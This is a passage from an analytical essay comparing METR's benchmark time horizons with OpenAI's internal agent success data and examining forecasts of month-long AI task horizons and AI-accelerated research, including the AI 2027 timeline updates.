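- An AI classifier decides whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI leaves out tasks with an uncertain outcome, and its graph of success over time omits points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

A follow-up in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimates how often agents complete tasks on their own:

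| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

AI's success on ordinary requests has risen along with its time horizons, though the requests all come from one AI company. This makes it harder to defend Witkin's argument that METR's benchmark gives almost no evidence about whether AI might soon replace many knowledge workers.

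Some of the rise may come from the choice of tasks, though. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, relays OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed what they delegate as the models improved. It also reports that agents succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor a training run and 72% of technical questions, but only 29% of the time when building environments for training and testing models and 25% when writing the software that runs finished models.

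Monitoring and technical help are also where OpenAI saw notable growth in agent use between January and August. Suppose, for example, that agents did only two kinds of work, monitoring and writing the software that runs models. If monitoring rose from none of the requests to 39% of them, overall success would rise from 25% to 46% without any improvement in the models. But researchers who trust agents more may give them harder tasks of the same length, which would hide some of the models' improvement.

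In OpenAI's September report, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months had also involved at least one human intervention. Naam notes that OpenAI updated its method for the November report, so the success rates in the two reports don't form a single series.

In the same September report, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. The agents succeeded on 35% of tasks of four to eight hours, so they presumably can't complete most multi-day tasks without help.

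### Minutes instead of hours

Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that METR's chart is badly misleading about real work. He puts the 80% horizon in actual use at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Google published a chart similar to OpenAI's, but for a single period, when it released its Gemini Argon model. When Naam converts the models' scores on Epoch's capability index into METR's hours, the horizons are 33 times as long as in actual use for OpenAI and 41 times for Google. He also says the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend implies.

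The 16-minute figure is based on OpenAI's success rates, which Naam raised to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for errors in the tools that agents use. He says this uncertainty doesn't change his overall conclusions much.

METR's formula gives a similar answer from just the two success rates in OpenAI's headline. If the tasks in each group are treated as having the geometric mean of its limits as their length, 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the horizons are:

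| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, since he adjusted the data first. An 80% horizon of a few minutes is also far shorter than the tasks in this calculation, so it depends heavily on the assumed curve. If agents had succeeded at 32% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 28 minutes, while the 50% horizon would rise by only seven or eight minutes.

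In this calculation, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, which is within the range of METR's estimates. The 80% horizon grew by less than a third in seven months. Naam's claim that progress is much slower in practice therefore fits only the 80% figures, which are less certain than the 50% figures.

### Why the two scales are hard to compare

METR's times are for people new to the code, while OpenAI's researchers often know the code they are asking about. If OpenAI estimates how long such a researcher would take, its estimates will be shorter than METR's for the same work. On METR's small fixes, outside contractors needed 64 to 93 minutes more than maintainers. Adding this to Naam's 16 minutes gives 80 to 109 minutes, which reduces the gap from a factor of 33 to a factor of five to seven.

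Naam acknowledges this effect and says it could be as large as tenfold, but he thinks the gap is too big for it to explain. The same correction is much smaller for longer tasks. It would raise the 50% horizon from 2 hours 13 minutes to about three and a half hours, still far below the 16 hours or more that METR measured for Claude Mythos Preview.

Bad requests have a large effect on the 80% horizon. METR checks that its tasks are possible, but a busy researcher may ask for something that can't be done. If one request in ten is impossible, an AI must succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. With b at 0.6, this higher requirement cuts the 80% horizon by more than half and the 50% horizon by about a quarter. If one request in four is impossible, even a perfect AI can't reach 80%. However, unclear requests are part of real work, and a good employee would ask for clarification.

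Leaving out uncertain outcomes can also shift the result. Suppose an agent succeeds at 32 of 100 tasks, fails at 38, and the outcomes of the other 30 are uncertain. The reported rate would be 46% (32 of 70), but the true rate could be from 32% to 62%. The classifier may also miss errors. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

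The benchmark side of Naam's comparison is also uncertain, because his figures of nine hours for OpenAI's model and six for Google's are converted index scores, not test results. Mythos Preview's four hours on METR's chart is 15 times as long as 16 minutes, although the two figures are for different companies' models.

AI seems considerably less successful at OpenAI's everyday work than at METR's tasks. But part of the factor of 33 probably comes from differences between the two ways of counting hours, and we can't tell from the available data how large that part is.

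### Is it enough to succeed half the time?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticized claims about AI, wrote *Misplaced panic over AI progress* after METR published its result for Mythos Preview. He accepts that the model is much better at coding than its predecessors, but objects that a chart of 50% success doesn't measure reliability, which he considers the main problem with this kind of AI. The chart also covers only software, so an AI with a 16-hour horizon may still be unable to watch a new two-hour film and discuss the plot sensibly.

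METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow the same trend as the 50% horizon, but Marcus points out that nobody has the data for 95% or 99%. OpenAI's figures give some reason to doubt that the trends match, since they imply that the 50% horizon grew much faster than the 80% horizon.

A reader of Marcus's essay argues that the required success rate depends on who checks the work. Suppose a company would pay a person $1,600 to do a 16-hour task. An AI's attempt costs $100, and an expert can check the result in an hour for another $100. If the AI fails half the time and a person then does the task, the average cost is $1,000. The company would save money at any success rate above 12.5%. But if checking takes eight hours, the average cost at 50% success is $1,700, which is more than paying a person to do the task from the start. If nobody checks and the work goes straight to a customer,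 the reader thinks the AI needs to succeed 95% to 99.9% of the time.

OpenAI's spending fits the first case. At list prices, its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October, even though the agents failed most tasks that take people four to eight hours. Researchers can often see quickly whether code runs. An hour of checking is less likely to find what is wrong with a project that lasts months, so agents would have to succeed more often to be worth using there.

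### Extending the trend to one month

METR counts a working month as 167 hours. Mythos Preview's time horizon was at least 16 hours in early 2026. Going from 16 to 167 hours takes about 3.4 doublings (log₂(167/16)). That would take about 12 months at METR's latest estimate of 3.6 months per doubling, or about 24 months at the rate it reported in 2025, seven months per doubling.

The starting point matters as well, because the 95% interval from METR's task sampling runs from 8.5 to 55 hours:

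| Horizon at the start | Doublings to 167 hours | Time at 3.6 months each | Time at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 hours | 4.3 | 15 months | 30 months |
| 16 hours | 3.4 | 12 months | 24 months |
| 55 hours | 1.6 | 6 months | 11 months |

The range of 6 to 30 months, counted from early 2026, ends in the second half of 2028. The summary of METR's research mentioned above gives a range of 2027 to 2031 for month-long tasks.

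*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information's report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, can complete tasks that take people about a working week. Starting from this newer figure of 40 hours, a one-month horizon is about two doublings away, which would take 7 months at the faster rate or 14 at the slower one. The new figure fits the faster trend, which would have taken a 16-hour horizon to 42 hours in five months. It doesn't independently confirm that trend if METR used the same result to estimate it.

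All of these dates are for 50% success on tests. At 80% success, Mythos Preview's time horizon is four hours, which would have to double 5.4 times to reach a month. That would take 19 months at the faster rate and 38 at the slower one. OpenAI's data are a better starting point for forecasting real work. The horizon of 2 hours 13 minutes calculated for October would need 6.2 more doublings to reach a month, which would take 22 to 44 months. Naam's 80% horizon of 16 minutes would need 9.3 doublings, or 33 to 65 months, so it would reach a month in 2029 at the earliest.

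### Why growth might speed up or slow down

METR found that an exponential curve fitted horizons from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a certain date. It also considered a logistic curve, which starts out exponential and then levels off. METR had seen no sign of leveling off, but the data can't rule out a later slowdown. METR notes that the early part of a logistic curve looks exponential, so tiny differences in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

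The cost of reinforcement learning could slow growth. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a sizable share of spending on computing. If a company spends $1 million on reinforcement learning and $99 million on everything else, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning adds only $9 million to the budget. The next two tenfold increases add $90 million and $900 million.

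Marcus expects other limits. He attributes much of the recent progress to tools that run and verify code, which may help less with problems that a program can't check. He also thinks the forecasters extrapolate too far, like someone who sees a baby double its weight in four months and assumes that it will keep doubling until college.

Growth in the horizon could also speed up at long lengths because the same small gain in reliability adds more steps when reliability is already high. If an AI must get every step of a chain right, raising its chance of success at each step from 90% to 91% adds less than one step to the chain it can complete half the time. Raising it from 98% to 99% doubles the length, from 34 steps to 69. This doesn't guarantee acceleration, because the last errors may be the hardest to remove.

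A steady change in the doubling time matters more for distant forecasts than for near ones. Starting again from 16 hours, with a first doubling of 3.6 months:

| Each doubling takes | Time to one month of work (167 hours) | Time to one year of work (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 11 months | 19 months |
| The same time | 12 months | 25 months |
| 10% more time than the last | 14 months | 34 months |

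In the first row, the doublings get shorter so fast that infinitely many fit into 36 months. A forecaster can therefore use the same data to predict enormous horizons within a few years by assuming even slight acceleration, or ordinary-looking growth by assuming a slight slowdown.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The main argument for acceleration is that AI now helps build better AI. In November 2026, METR reported on a study inside Anthropic. Its main finding, as summarized in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), is that Anthropic's capabilities improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the previous twelve months, measured by an internal version of Epoch's index. METR thinks AI is probably responsible for most of the current acceleration. Cotra works at METR but wasn't part of the study.

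She argues that researchers must have sped up by far more than a factor of two. Progress comes partly from larger training runs, so if those grow at the old rate, better methods have to arrive two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labor speeds up, labor must speed up by the square of the speedup in methods, or four to nine times. Because good ideas also get harder to find, she guesses that labor is now about ten times as fast.

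Cotra says that if this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year. Under the same model, this might not happen, because experiments need computers that AI can't simply create, and because as ideas get harder, it takes an ever larger speedup just to maintain the pace.

Other evidence suggests a smaller acceleration. According to the Russian news report, OpenAI's internal version of Epoch's index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 17% faster than Epoch's own estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. By the rule of thumb that five points double the 80% horizon, the doubling time would be 3.7 months instead of 4.3. Naam adds that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its competitors, and that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of it to higher spending and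 other inputs.

### What the forecasters assume

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, based its 2025 scenario, AI 2027, partly on a scale like METR's. According to Naam, the group originally forecast that AIs would by now complete software tasks that take people several months, and by the end of 2027 tasks that take more than a year. He credits the group with recognizing that task times on a benchmark could differ a lot from those in real work.

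The group has since checked its predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). Measurable progress during 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. If progress continued at 65% of that pace, the rapid advance that the scenario placed in 2027 would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. Before counting any help from AI, they expected progress to be even slower, because computing power and the number of researchers could not keep growing as fast.

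METR's study of Anthropic led Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) to change their forecast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they calculate that AI is speeding up progress by about 1.7 times, which puts it five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher at some point in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. "Superhuman" here means roughly that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They changed the forecast because of the estimated speedup at one company, not because anyone had seen an AI complete months of work.

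In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that forecasts should move earlier but puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He writes that past observations are noisy and that small differences in acceleration can shift the dates dramatically. Lifland and colleagues say they published quickly and may have made modeling errors, though they doubt any would overturn their conclusions.

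Outsiders can't check the most important part of the case. METR's estimate for Anthropic ranges widely, from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, and Cotra reports that the published version omits most of the evidence its authors found most informative. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* adds that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks, which readers would need to judge whether the acceleration can continue. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible and wants every AI company to publish data as detailed as OpenAI's. OpenAI calls its own figures a "still partial" picture and thinks the law should require such reports.
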